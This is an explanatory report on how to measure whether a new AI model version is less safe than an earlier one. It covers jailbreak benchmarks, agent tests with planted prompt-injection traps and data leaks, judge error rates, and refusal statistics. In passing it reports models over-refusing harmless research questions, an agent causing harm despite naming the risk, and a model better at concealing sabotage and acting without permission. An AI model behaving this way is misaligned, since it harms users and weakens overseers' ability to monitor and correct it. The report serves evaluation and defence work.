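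This is good evidence that enforcing an arbitrary rule and enforcing a real one rely on a shared ability, at least when both are written in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that a score on one predicts a score on the other, because Guo and colleagues changed the ability through training and did not compare scores across many models. A rule also stops being a useful test once a model has been trained on it. For the company, a drop in the teapot score after an update is a good reason to check the address rule closely. A steady score is less reassuring, because the new version might follow rules as well as before but be worse at recognising an address.

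### Harmless subjects that a model learns to refuse

A jailbreak, an attack that gets a model past its refusals, can still produce a useless answer. Measuring this on dangerous subjects is difficult because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testers rarely have a version of the model without safety training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) solve both problems by making models refuse subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbreak the models and mark the answers.

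They measure the loss of accuracy as

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share of answers obtained by the attack that are correct, so questions the model still refuses don't count. The company could train a copy of its assistant to refuse questions about postage. If the original gets 90% of postage questions right and the attacked copy gets 45% of its answers right, the tax is 50% because accuracy fell by half.

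Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. They used the system prompt to tell some models to refuse a subject, and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous goods without changing the numbers. Claude refused 92.8% of these. Because odd wording can make a problem harder, they also wrote a version about unicorns and other fantasy subjects, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

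They tested eight attacks on five benchmarks. One attack reduced accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%, while some others barely reduced accuracy at all. How often an attack got past the refusals was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. On the reworded problems, some attacks obtained an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack success rate that counts every answer as a success can therefore exaggerate how much useful help an attacker gets.

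The loss of capability caused by jailbreaking may be disappearing in stronger models. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss did not shrink with size among three Llama 3.1 models, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss in Anthropic's stronger models than in its weaker ones. Over 28 attacks and five biology and science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Many of these attacks disguise the text, and weaker models often fail to decode it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest attack, and they advise developers not to rely on a loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe.

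The loss also depends on which harmless subject the tester picks. The average loss across the models was 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on a science test that requires more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, some of the attacks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6. If the company asked about opening hours instead of postage, it could easily reach a different conclusion about how much an attack impairs the assistant.

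These tests estimate how useful an answer would be if the safeguards failed, but they are a poor guide to how often the safeguards fail. A copy of the model recently trained to refuse postage questions may resist attacks more or less than a model with months of safety training. The company would also have to repeat the refusal training for every version, and chance variation between training runs could look like a regression. Zhu and colleagues avoid this training by applying their attacks to science questions that the models would answer anyway. This isolates the attack's effect on answer quality but doesn't test the safeguards, so they measured evasion of Anthropic's classifiers separately, with 25 harmful biology prompts.

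### Dummy data and harmless tools

The company can also test the address rule itself and make only the customers fictional. It fills a test database with invented people and connects the assistant to an email tool that delivers to a local mailbox. An adversarial prompt asks the assistant to send Anna's address to Ben, and a program then searches Ben's mailbox for the address. The SSP-Bench privacy test similarly used invented details in documents. Newer benchmarks use this approach to test agents, which are models that act through tools.

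*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has 212 tasks for coding agents, each with a trap such as a malicious instruction in a project file. The passwords are fake, and any data the agent leaks goes to a receiver inside the test environment. A program checks the receiver's records, the files and the databases for the specific harm. These can be better evidence than the agent's transcript. For example, a command to install a software package looks ordinary in the transcript even if the package sends out a password, but the receiver's records show that the password arrived.

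An agent that fails to install the package leaks nothing, so it would look safe only because it failed at the task. To catch this, each task has a harmless twin that requires the same work but contains no trap. A task counts towards the safety score only if the agent can complete its twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible tasks. For the company's assistant, the twin could be a request from Anna for her own address. If an update broke the connection to the database, the assistant would pass every test of the address rule, and only the twin would reveal the fault.

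The 20.9% doesn't measure how often the agent causes harm in ordinary work. Feng and colleagues used a small model to adjust the tasks, aiming for traps that it fell into and twins that it could complete. They also designed every task so that the agent had to encounter the trap.

The tools can be fake as well. A mock tool returns a scripted reply and does nothing else, so tests with it take few resources and are easy to repeat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, argue that scripted replies are too crude because some attacks work over many steps, changing a file or the agent's memory and exploiting the change later. In their tests, agents use real tools on dummy inboxes, web pages and financial accounts. The researchers separately score whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it finished the job.

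Feng and colleagues found that agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack, while others explicitly identified a risk and then caused the harm anyway. A judge that relies only on what an agent writes about danger can therefore fail agents that avoided harm and pass agents that caused it.

Dummy data leaves the smallest gap between the test and the real rule, but some gap remains. The test database might keep every address in a dedicated field, while the live one has addresses scattered through years of staff notes. Live tools may also have wider permissions than test tools.

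Dummy data also works only for some harms. Leaking data, deleting files and making payments are harmful because of whom they affect, so a test can replace the victim with an invented one. A correct answer to a dangerous chemistry question is dangerous even in a test, so the tester has to change the question.

### Requests with the dangerous detail removed

The mildest change is to leave out the technical detail. The prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* state a harmful intent but contain no procedures. These prompts are safer to store and still contain an intent for the model to detect, but a model that complies could write the missing procedure itself.

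Deleting the words that make a prompt harmful, or replacing them with harmless ones, removes this danger. The company might turn a request for a stranger's home address into "Give me the BLANK of the customer who reviewed this kettle." The original breaks the rule, but the new version might be asking for the customer's star rating, which is public on the website. The assistant could reasonably ask what is missing or explain which details it can share. If it refuses, it may be reacting only to the words "of the customer". Because the blank removes the cue that a good safeguard would detect, the assistant can be right to comply and wrong to refuse.

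Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, provide direct evidence of such mistakes. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases like "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the request may also learn to refuse those phrases. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from requests in a safety training set, and confirmed that it would answer what remained. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused these harmless remainders before and after safety training.

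| Test request | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Same, lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general request left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

All of these requests are harmless, so every refusal is an error. If the company counted a refusal as a pass, training on refusals alone would appear to raise the model's safety from 3.6% to 100%. In a related experiment, the same model trained on refusals and general harmless examples refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. Its attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts was 1.4% or less, so testing with those prompts alone would not have revealed the problem.

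These were small models with simple training, and better ones respond to meaning. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared AdvBench prompts with and without alarming words, and a Qwen model refused 100% of both. Its refusals of harmful requests evidently didn't depend on keywords, although a small effect could be missed when both rates are 100%. The same model also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) similarly found that models sometimes refused neutral educational questions because they contained sensitive words.

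Together these results suggest that capable models detect harmful meaning but also overreact to certain words. A placeholder usually removes the harmful meaning but may leave those words in place. *Intent Laundering* found that published safety datasets contain far more openly sinister words than real attackers would use. Deleting those words from an unrealistically obvious prompt may leave nothing to detect, and neither version closely resembles what an attacker would write.

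Blanks also make non-answers hard to interpret. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with missing information. In one condition, with OpenAI's Codex running the model GLM-5.3, 112 of 141 runs broke no rule but left the task unfinished. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of those 112, so a program that counted them all as careful behaviour would be wrong about roughly half.

Task completion can also be misleading. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that continued without noticing that a critical detail was missing, and calls the cases that turned out well "safety-by-luck". In one test, Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email even though the instruction was visibly cut off. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake and delayed a harmless action by asking unnecessary questions.

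*STAR-1* (2025) has a model rewrite harmful requests by replacing the dangerous words with harmless ones, so that a question about breaking into a house becomes one about breaking into a locked spreadsheet. The new question is clearly one a safe model should answer. Prompts like these test over-refusal well, but they can't show whether the model would refuse the original.

The company needs matched pairs for that, like those in *How I Aligned Your Model*, which gives each harmful prompt a nearly identical harmless version. Suppose the company privately keeps 100 real requests for addresses, and versions A and B each refuse 95 of them. Of the 100 matching requests with blanks, A refuses 90 and B refuses 10. B protects addresses as well as A and is much better at recognising when there is nothing to protect, but it would look far worse if scored only on the blanks, with refusal as a pass. If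 B had instead refused 60 of the real requests and 90 of the blanks, its score on the blanks would have matched A's and hidden a serious regression.

### When a stand-in predicts the real case

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the clearest version of the objection to stand-ins. A tester could define undesirable behaviour as writing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this precise definition without error, but the score would have nothing to do with safety. Their point, which is about attack success rates in general, is that measuring a badly chosen concept accurately doesn't justify broad claims about safety. In this report's terms, a test can have an exact check and still lack construct validity.

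The objection is valid against anyone who reports a teapot score as a safety score, but not against Kim and colleagues' narrower use of "purple". They use the word to measure enforcement and never suggest that it is dangerous. An arbitrary rule has an advantage here because nobody can blame a failure on a vague definition or an unreliable judge. Benchmarks that use real harmful prompts still have to define harm. Kim and colleagues found that simple output filters built on the benchmarks' own definitions nearly solved several existing safety benchmarks, although those definitions had serious flaws.

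The advantage is even greater in regression testing. If the assistant kept the teapot rule in 99% of attempts before an update and 90% afterwards, and repeated runs confirm the difference, something about how it follows rules under pressure has changed. The company doesn't need a theory of harm to know that this change deserves investigation.

Kim and colleagues say that their results cast doubt on the enforcement of more complex definitions, which suggests that a system that can't enforce a trivial rule can't enforce a difficult one. This is plausible but not certain, because developers put far more training into refusing dangerous requests than into avoiding the word "purple". As the word filter shows, a system that can enforce a trivial rule can't necessarily enforce a difficult one, so a failure on an arbitrary rule is more informative than a pass.

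To claim that a stand-in predicts real behaviour, a tester needs data on both. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to apply this requirement to studies of how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. Researchers can't ethically have people carry out attacks, so volunteers attempt harmless proxy tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should show that results on a proxy predict results on other, similar tasks before they extend the findings to dangerous ones.

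The proposed standard is inconsistent and lenient. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other task. The appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, but for a simple prediction from one score, that gives an R² of only about 0.06. Reaching 0.25 would take a correlation of 0.5. Even the stricter version allows nearly three quarters of the variation to go unexplained, so a proxy could pass it and still be wrong about many individual models.

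Vaccaro and colleagues sketch a formula that estimates the probability that a proxy is valid from its similarity to the target across 18 features, such as complexity and required expertise. In their example, a harmless biology task with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. With the same illustrative numbers, a task with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance, which can't be right. They present the framework as an example, and researchers would have to fit it to real results before anyone could use it to approve a proxy.

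The company could apply the same principle on a small scale. It could run both the stand-ins and its private set of real address requests on every past version of the assistant it can still access, and check whether the two scores rise and fall together. For regression testing, changes in the scores between versions matter more than the scores themselves.

A company with few versions will learn little from this. With 12 pairs of changes, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Large developers could learn much more, because they save many intermediate versions during training and can test them all. But neighbouring versions are so alike that each adds less information than an independent model would. The relationship can also break down later if developers start training on the stand-in, much as antivirus makers programmed their products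 to detect imitation viruses.

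## How are responses scored, and how do scoring errors distort the result?

A few lines of code can check whether a response contains "teapot", but most real rules need a judge that can interpret the response. The company with the customer assistant could use a keyword list, a trained classifier, a language model with written instructions, or a person. All of these make mistakes, and a change in how often a judge makes them can look like a safety regression. Even an accurate judge measures the wrong thing if the tester treats every refusal as safe.

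### Keyword matching

A keyword scorer receives only the response and returns a match or no match. Some scorers look for phrases typical of a refusal, such as an apology, and count everything else as a successful attack. Others look for signs of compliance, such as an agreeable opening or the first line of a numbered list. Both kinds use almost no compute and always give the same text the same label.

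These checks fail because they react to wording. An assistant that apologises and then gives out the address passes the first kind of check. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, describes a run that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were proper refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scorers of the second kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses from modern models. If 1% of responses were harmful, such a scorer would flag 30.6% of all responses, and about 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

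### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful responses from safe ones. It usually receives both the prompt and the response, and returns either a label or a probability that the tester converts into a label by choosing a cut-off. Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are decoders, which write their verdict one token at a time. Others are encoders, which read the whole text at once and output a label directly. Encoders can be much smaller and faster. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) measured 245 responses per second for a 150-million-parameter encoder and 1.3 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on the same hardware.

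A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the response and a rubric (a written set of criteria). It returns a label or a score, often with a reason. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential early example, designed to stop vague or useless answers from counting as fully successful attacks. Its judge decides whether the response refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and any other response gets the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

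A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but the judge may still misapply them. According to Business Standard's summary of Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), model judges can miss harmful information and give higher scores to longer responses and to models from their own developer. They can also rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful details follow. A judge that made this error would miss the harmful answers that the larger Gemma-3 model gave after an ethical disclaimer.

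### Human reviewers

Testers usually check automatic judges against human ratings, but human raters also need a definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers the original request and the response and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. A clear refusal got 1, an evasive answer got 2, and partial help with caveats got 3, the lowest rating that counted as harmful. The reviewers rated the model's willingness to comply rather than whether its instructions would work, so a completely wrong answer could still count as harmful. This is a sensible way to test whether a safeguard holds, but it is poorly suited to estimating how much real help an attacker would get.

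Most of the labels came from paid workers who had passed a ten-example quiz. When the researchers checked 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the 5% disagreement rate is larger than most score differences between consecutive versions of a product.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without clear criteria for a successful attack. The company would have to decide, for example, whether confirming that a customer lives in Leeds breaks the address rule. If two reviewers disagree about that, a better model judge won't resolve the disagreement.

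### How accurate are automatic judges?

Developers often validate a judge on ordinary responses and then use it on responses to attacks, which can look very different. Schwinn and colleagues tested this by attacking four open models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that a classifier version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (This percentage is calculated from the paper's counts, because the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Schwinn and colleagues report that four other judges, including HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

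Judges should do better than that in a normal regression run, because many of the responses will be plain refusals, which most judges label correctly. This sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged. The judges were also specialised models from 2024. The study is strong evidence that flags need checking, but it can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

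False alarms also accumulate when an attacker can try again. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 50 harmless responses to the same request is 78%. A company that runs each prompt several times and counts any flagged response as a failure has the same problem on a smaller scale.

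Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges on 563,216 responses from 16 models. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and the corresponding measure for that pair was only 0.033. Part of their disagreement may come from converting StrongREJECT's graded scores into yes-or-no labels, but the result still suggests that the choice of rubric can matter as much as the choice of model.

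Encoders trained on the majority vote of the seven judges were also tested on 42,899 responses from four newer models. The smaller encoder missed 42.2% of the responses labelled harmful, a larger one with 400 million parameters missed 14.6%, and Llama Guard 4 missed 65.8%. But the larger encoder raised more false alarms, and only 30.4% of its flags were correct, compared with 51.9% for the smaller one. A Claude judge missed only 0.6% but flagged a quarter of all the responses.

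Those error rates are less informative than they look because the labels came with the test prompts, and nobody labelled the 42,899 responses. If a model safely declined a prompt labelled harmful, a judge that correctly passed the response would be marked as missing harm. One of the two strongest judges also follows the protocol of AILuminate, the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts and their labels. The study provides good evidence that encoders are fast and that judges disagree, but weaker evidence about which judge is right.

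Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter, with slower judges for harder cases. Their encoders take only the last question and answer as input, so they can miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

### What judge errors do to the score

Suppose a judge flags a share *s* of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and a share *f* of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If the true share of harmful responses is *r*, the rate that the company sees is

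$$r_{\text{observed}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relationship in a slightly different notation. The table applies it to 10,000 responses and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90.

| Version | Harmful responses | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1%) | 0.03 | 90 | 297 | 3.87% |
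| B, twice as harmful | 200 (2%) | 0.03 | 180 | 294 | 4.74% |
| B, equally harmful, new answering style | 100 (1%) | 0.04 | 90 | 396 | 4.86% |

Harmful responses double in the second row, but the observed rate rises by less than a quarter. In the third row, responses have not become more dangerous, yet the apparent regression is larger than the real one in the second row. Perhaps version B now repeats the customer's request before declining it, and the judge scores the quotation as harmful.

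Errors can also hide a regression. Suppose version B is twice as harmful but opens every answer with a polite warning, and the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.45. Version B's observed rate would be 3.84%, slightly lower than version A's. Using the same judge for both versions therefore doesn't make their scores comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. They add that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

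If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with a confidence interval around the corrected score. For version A, the estimator gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, which is the correct 1%.

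The correction can make the estimate worse if the judge's error rates have changed between versions. If the company applies version A's error rates to the third row of the table, it gets 2.1%, and a harmless change of style looks like a doubling of harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that sharing one set of error rates between models can even reverse the direction of a comparison. The company therefore needs people to label many responses from both versions. If a judge wrongly flags 15 of 500 harmless responses, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.9%, which is too wide a range to tell the third row from the first. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point either way would take about 4,500 harmless responses.

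It is often easier to have people read every flagged response, ideally without knowing which version wrote it. In a suite of 500 prompts, that might mean reading a few dozen responses, and it removes the false flags. Misses are harder to find. In the first row of the table, the 9,613 unflagged responses include 10 harmful ones that the judge missed, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 misses on average. The company would learn more by testing the judge on responses that people already know to be harmful, written in the style of the new version.

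The correction formula cannot produce a useful estimate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or below. These were ordinary defects rather than responses to attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

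### Why a refusal isn't always safe

All of this assumes the judge is applying the right criterion. Many tests check for refusals, which are easier to recognise than good answers. Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations define a safety evaluation more broadly, as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. For each response, the judge should assess whether the model did the right thing with that input.

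The clearest example concerns suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every question about them would get a perfect refusal score while offering no support and directing nobody to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's conclusion: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." But an answer that engages warmly and supplies a method is far worse than a refusal, so a judge has to check both whether the response offers support and whether it gives harmful information.

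*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. A refusal count would miss that failure. The research organisation Transluce instead scored 14 kinds of behaviour in more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide.

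Anthropic says the right response to biology and cybersecurity requests is "rarely a flat refusal". A model should help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out operational details that would enable harm. For instance, it should explain how to protect a network without writing an attack on one.

Ryan and Business Standard also report that Anthropic wants subject experts to help define a good response and measurement specialists to decide how to sample and score it. Anthropic advises testers to decide what they want to measure before they start, check automatic graders against human experts, and report their uncertainty and test settings. It also recommends simulated conversations, because a model can handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In Anthropic's own simulations, a model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate response.

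This is sound advice, but it makes the judge's job harder. Two people will usually agree on whether a response is a refusal, but less often on whether it offered enough support or left out enough detail. The rule about failing whole conversations also lets false alarms accumulate. A judge that scored each reply separately and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones would fail about 26% of harmless ten-reply conversations. A company that switches from counting refusals to judging quality should check its judge against people again, since the old error rates no longer apply.

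### Why harmless requests belong in the same test

A test needs harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones to catch a model that refuses everything. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 with synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm, which it grouped into clear risks, harmless requests such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous cases.

*RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard, measures how often models refuse biology prompts. It gives each model 47 harmless research prompts five times each, along with borderline and dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and dangerous uses). A separate set of clearly dangerous prompts tests whether the model refuses when it should. The main score is Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores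 0.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 4% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10% | 4% | 0.06 |

The first column is calculated from the other two, so rounding could shift it by a point. The first six models look almost identical on dangerous prompts alone, but Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the harmless research questions and Grok 4.20 refused 3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.7, a large change for biologists that an attack success rate would not show.

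The leaderboard also shows how replacing a judge can make results harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless prompts, 20 points less than Opus 4.7. But two of the three models that had judged the earlier responses were no longer available, and *RefusalBench* had to replace them, so some of the drop could come from the new judges. A company in this position should have the new judge score the stored responses of both versions, which requires keeping responses as well as labels.

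Combining the two refusal rates into one number, Youden's *J*, loses information too. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same *J*, although one refuses nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. *J* also weights the two errors equally, which few people would accept for dangerous biology.

The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It gives more weight to refusing the harmful requests. Its five evaluations include a version of FORTRESS, which has a separate rubric for each prompt, and a test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. To limit disputes over the right answer, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns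 and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation. That makes refusal a more reasonable measure than it would be elsewhere, although the index's risk taxonomy includes self-harm, where a bare refusal can be the wrong response.

A weighted average can still hide a regression. Suppose refusals count twice as much as harmless answers. Version A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while version B refuses 94% and answers 88%. Both score 92, but version B complies with three times as many harmful requests. The company should check both rates before the average.

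It should also record what produced each refusal. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from blocks by the API, the service through which customers use the model. The distinction matters for its rankings because it tests proprietary models through their developers' APIs but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A proprietary model could therefore score well partly because of a filter that the open models didn't have during testing.

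Within one product, the same record would reveal the hidden regression described earlier, in which version B refuses less often and a filter compensates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that safeguards that block a model's actions also limit what developers can learn about how it would behave without them. To learn this about version B, its developer would have to run it with the filter turned off in a closed test environment.

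## When does a changed score show that a new version is less safe?

A higher attack success rate shows that version B is less safe than version A only if the company tested both in the same way and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With 500 prompts, even a doubling of the attack success rate can leave some doubt about whether chance caused it, and a small change in the test settings can shift the rate more than most updates do.

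### System cards and release gates

Developers compare a new model with its predecessor and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's behaviour.

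The June card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, similarly reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reported that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them while Anthropic worked on a fix in training. Those updates protect people who use claude.ai, but a company that builds its own product on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its product can still have the regressions.

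In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on image prompts, and that a regression on hate "is not statistically significant". The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, which makes misbehaviour harder for OpenAI to monitor. Attack success rates would not reveal this decline.

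A new version can be less safe than the old one and still be safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and more likely to act without permission when using a computer. Anthropic judged that neither change affected its decision to deploy the model.

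It can be hard to tell which earlier version a card refers to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers new releases that have the same names as July versions still used in two OpenAI products. According to the Astra card, its figures for older models may come from later versions of them, and most scores from earlier cards can't be compared directly because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Readers should therefore compare models within one card. However, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page does list separate addenda for small updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026.

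Deployers, the companies that build products on other companies' models, often don't control when those models change. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a way for deployers to test updates before adopting them. The deployer writes a "production contract" stating what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and uses a release gate to compare each group's results with the contract. If a result crosses a threshold, someone has to review the update before the company adopts it. The company might then rewrite its prompts or switch to a fallback.

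The very small trial described earlier tested this method with 25 coding prompts, run three to five times each, and no attacks. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable from model to model, while tasks that required strictly formatted output changed more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues took this as a sign that the provider had made an unannounced change, but they had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the different results equally well.

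A gate can block an update only if the provider lets customers postpone it. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, the deployer's tests can detect a problem only after the new version is in use. Zhou notes that in regulated industries, a significant shift in behaviour may require the company to reassess the product or notify the regulator.

### Comparing results prompt by prompt

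Suppose the company with the customer assistant runs its 500 prompts on both versions. Version A fails on 10 prompts and version B fails on 20, including 6 that version A also fails.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 476 | 14 | 490 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 480 | 20 | 500 |

Fourteen prompts got worse and 4 got better. The other 482 had the same result both times, so they don't favour either version. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 18 that changed. If the update had made no difference, each of them would have been as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

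$$p=2\sum_{k=14}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18}=\frac{8096}{262144}\approx 0.03$$

By the usual convention, a *p* below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A *p* of about 0.03 means that an update with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 97% chance that version B is worse.

If the company ignores the pairing and treats the runs as two unrelated samples of 500, the usual test gives a *p* of about 0.06, and an exact version gives about 0.09. If it follows the 0.05 convention, it would then conclude that the increase might be due to chance.

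Pairing helps because some prompts are harder than others for both versions. The two versions shared 6 failures, but we would expect only 0.4 (10 × 20 / 500) if their failures were unrelated. An unpaired test allows for the chance that version B got a harder set of prompts, although both versions got the same set. Removing that uncertainty cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.08 percentage points to 0.84. The 95% confidence interval for the increase becomes 0.3 to 3.7 points, instead of −0.1 to 4.1.

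The benefit depends on how many failures the versions share. In the example at the start of this report, version A failed on 10 prompts and version B on 15, with only 2 in common. Version B therefore failed on 13 prompts that version A passed, and passed 8 that version A failed, which gives a *p* of 0.38. This is weak evidence that version B is less safe overall. Someone still needs to read the 13 new failures, since one could be serious enough to stop the release.

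The company can use the paired test because it has the result for every prompt. The reader of a system card usually sees only overall rates, sometimes with a confidence interval for each, as in OpenAI's tests against known jailbreaks. Those are enough for only the unpaired calculation.

### When failures swap places

Suppose both versions fail on 10 of 500 prompts, but not the same 10. The attack success rate is 2% for both, and McNemar's test gives a *p* of 1 because equal numbers of prompts got better and worse. If the old failures were mildly rude replies and the new ones leaked addresses, neither the score nor the test would show the difference.

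The drift statistic in *RADE* detects such changes because it counts them in both directions. When new failures replace an equal number of old ones, 20 of 500 outcomes change, so the drift is 4%. In the worked example, 18 outcomes change and the drift is 3.6%.

*RADE* defines drift over the requests that a system receives in use but estimates it on the regression set. If that set consists of adversarial prompts, a 4% drift doesn't mean that 4% of customers will notice a difference.

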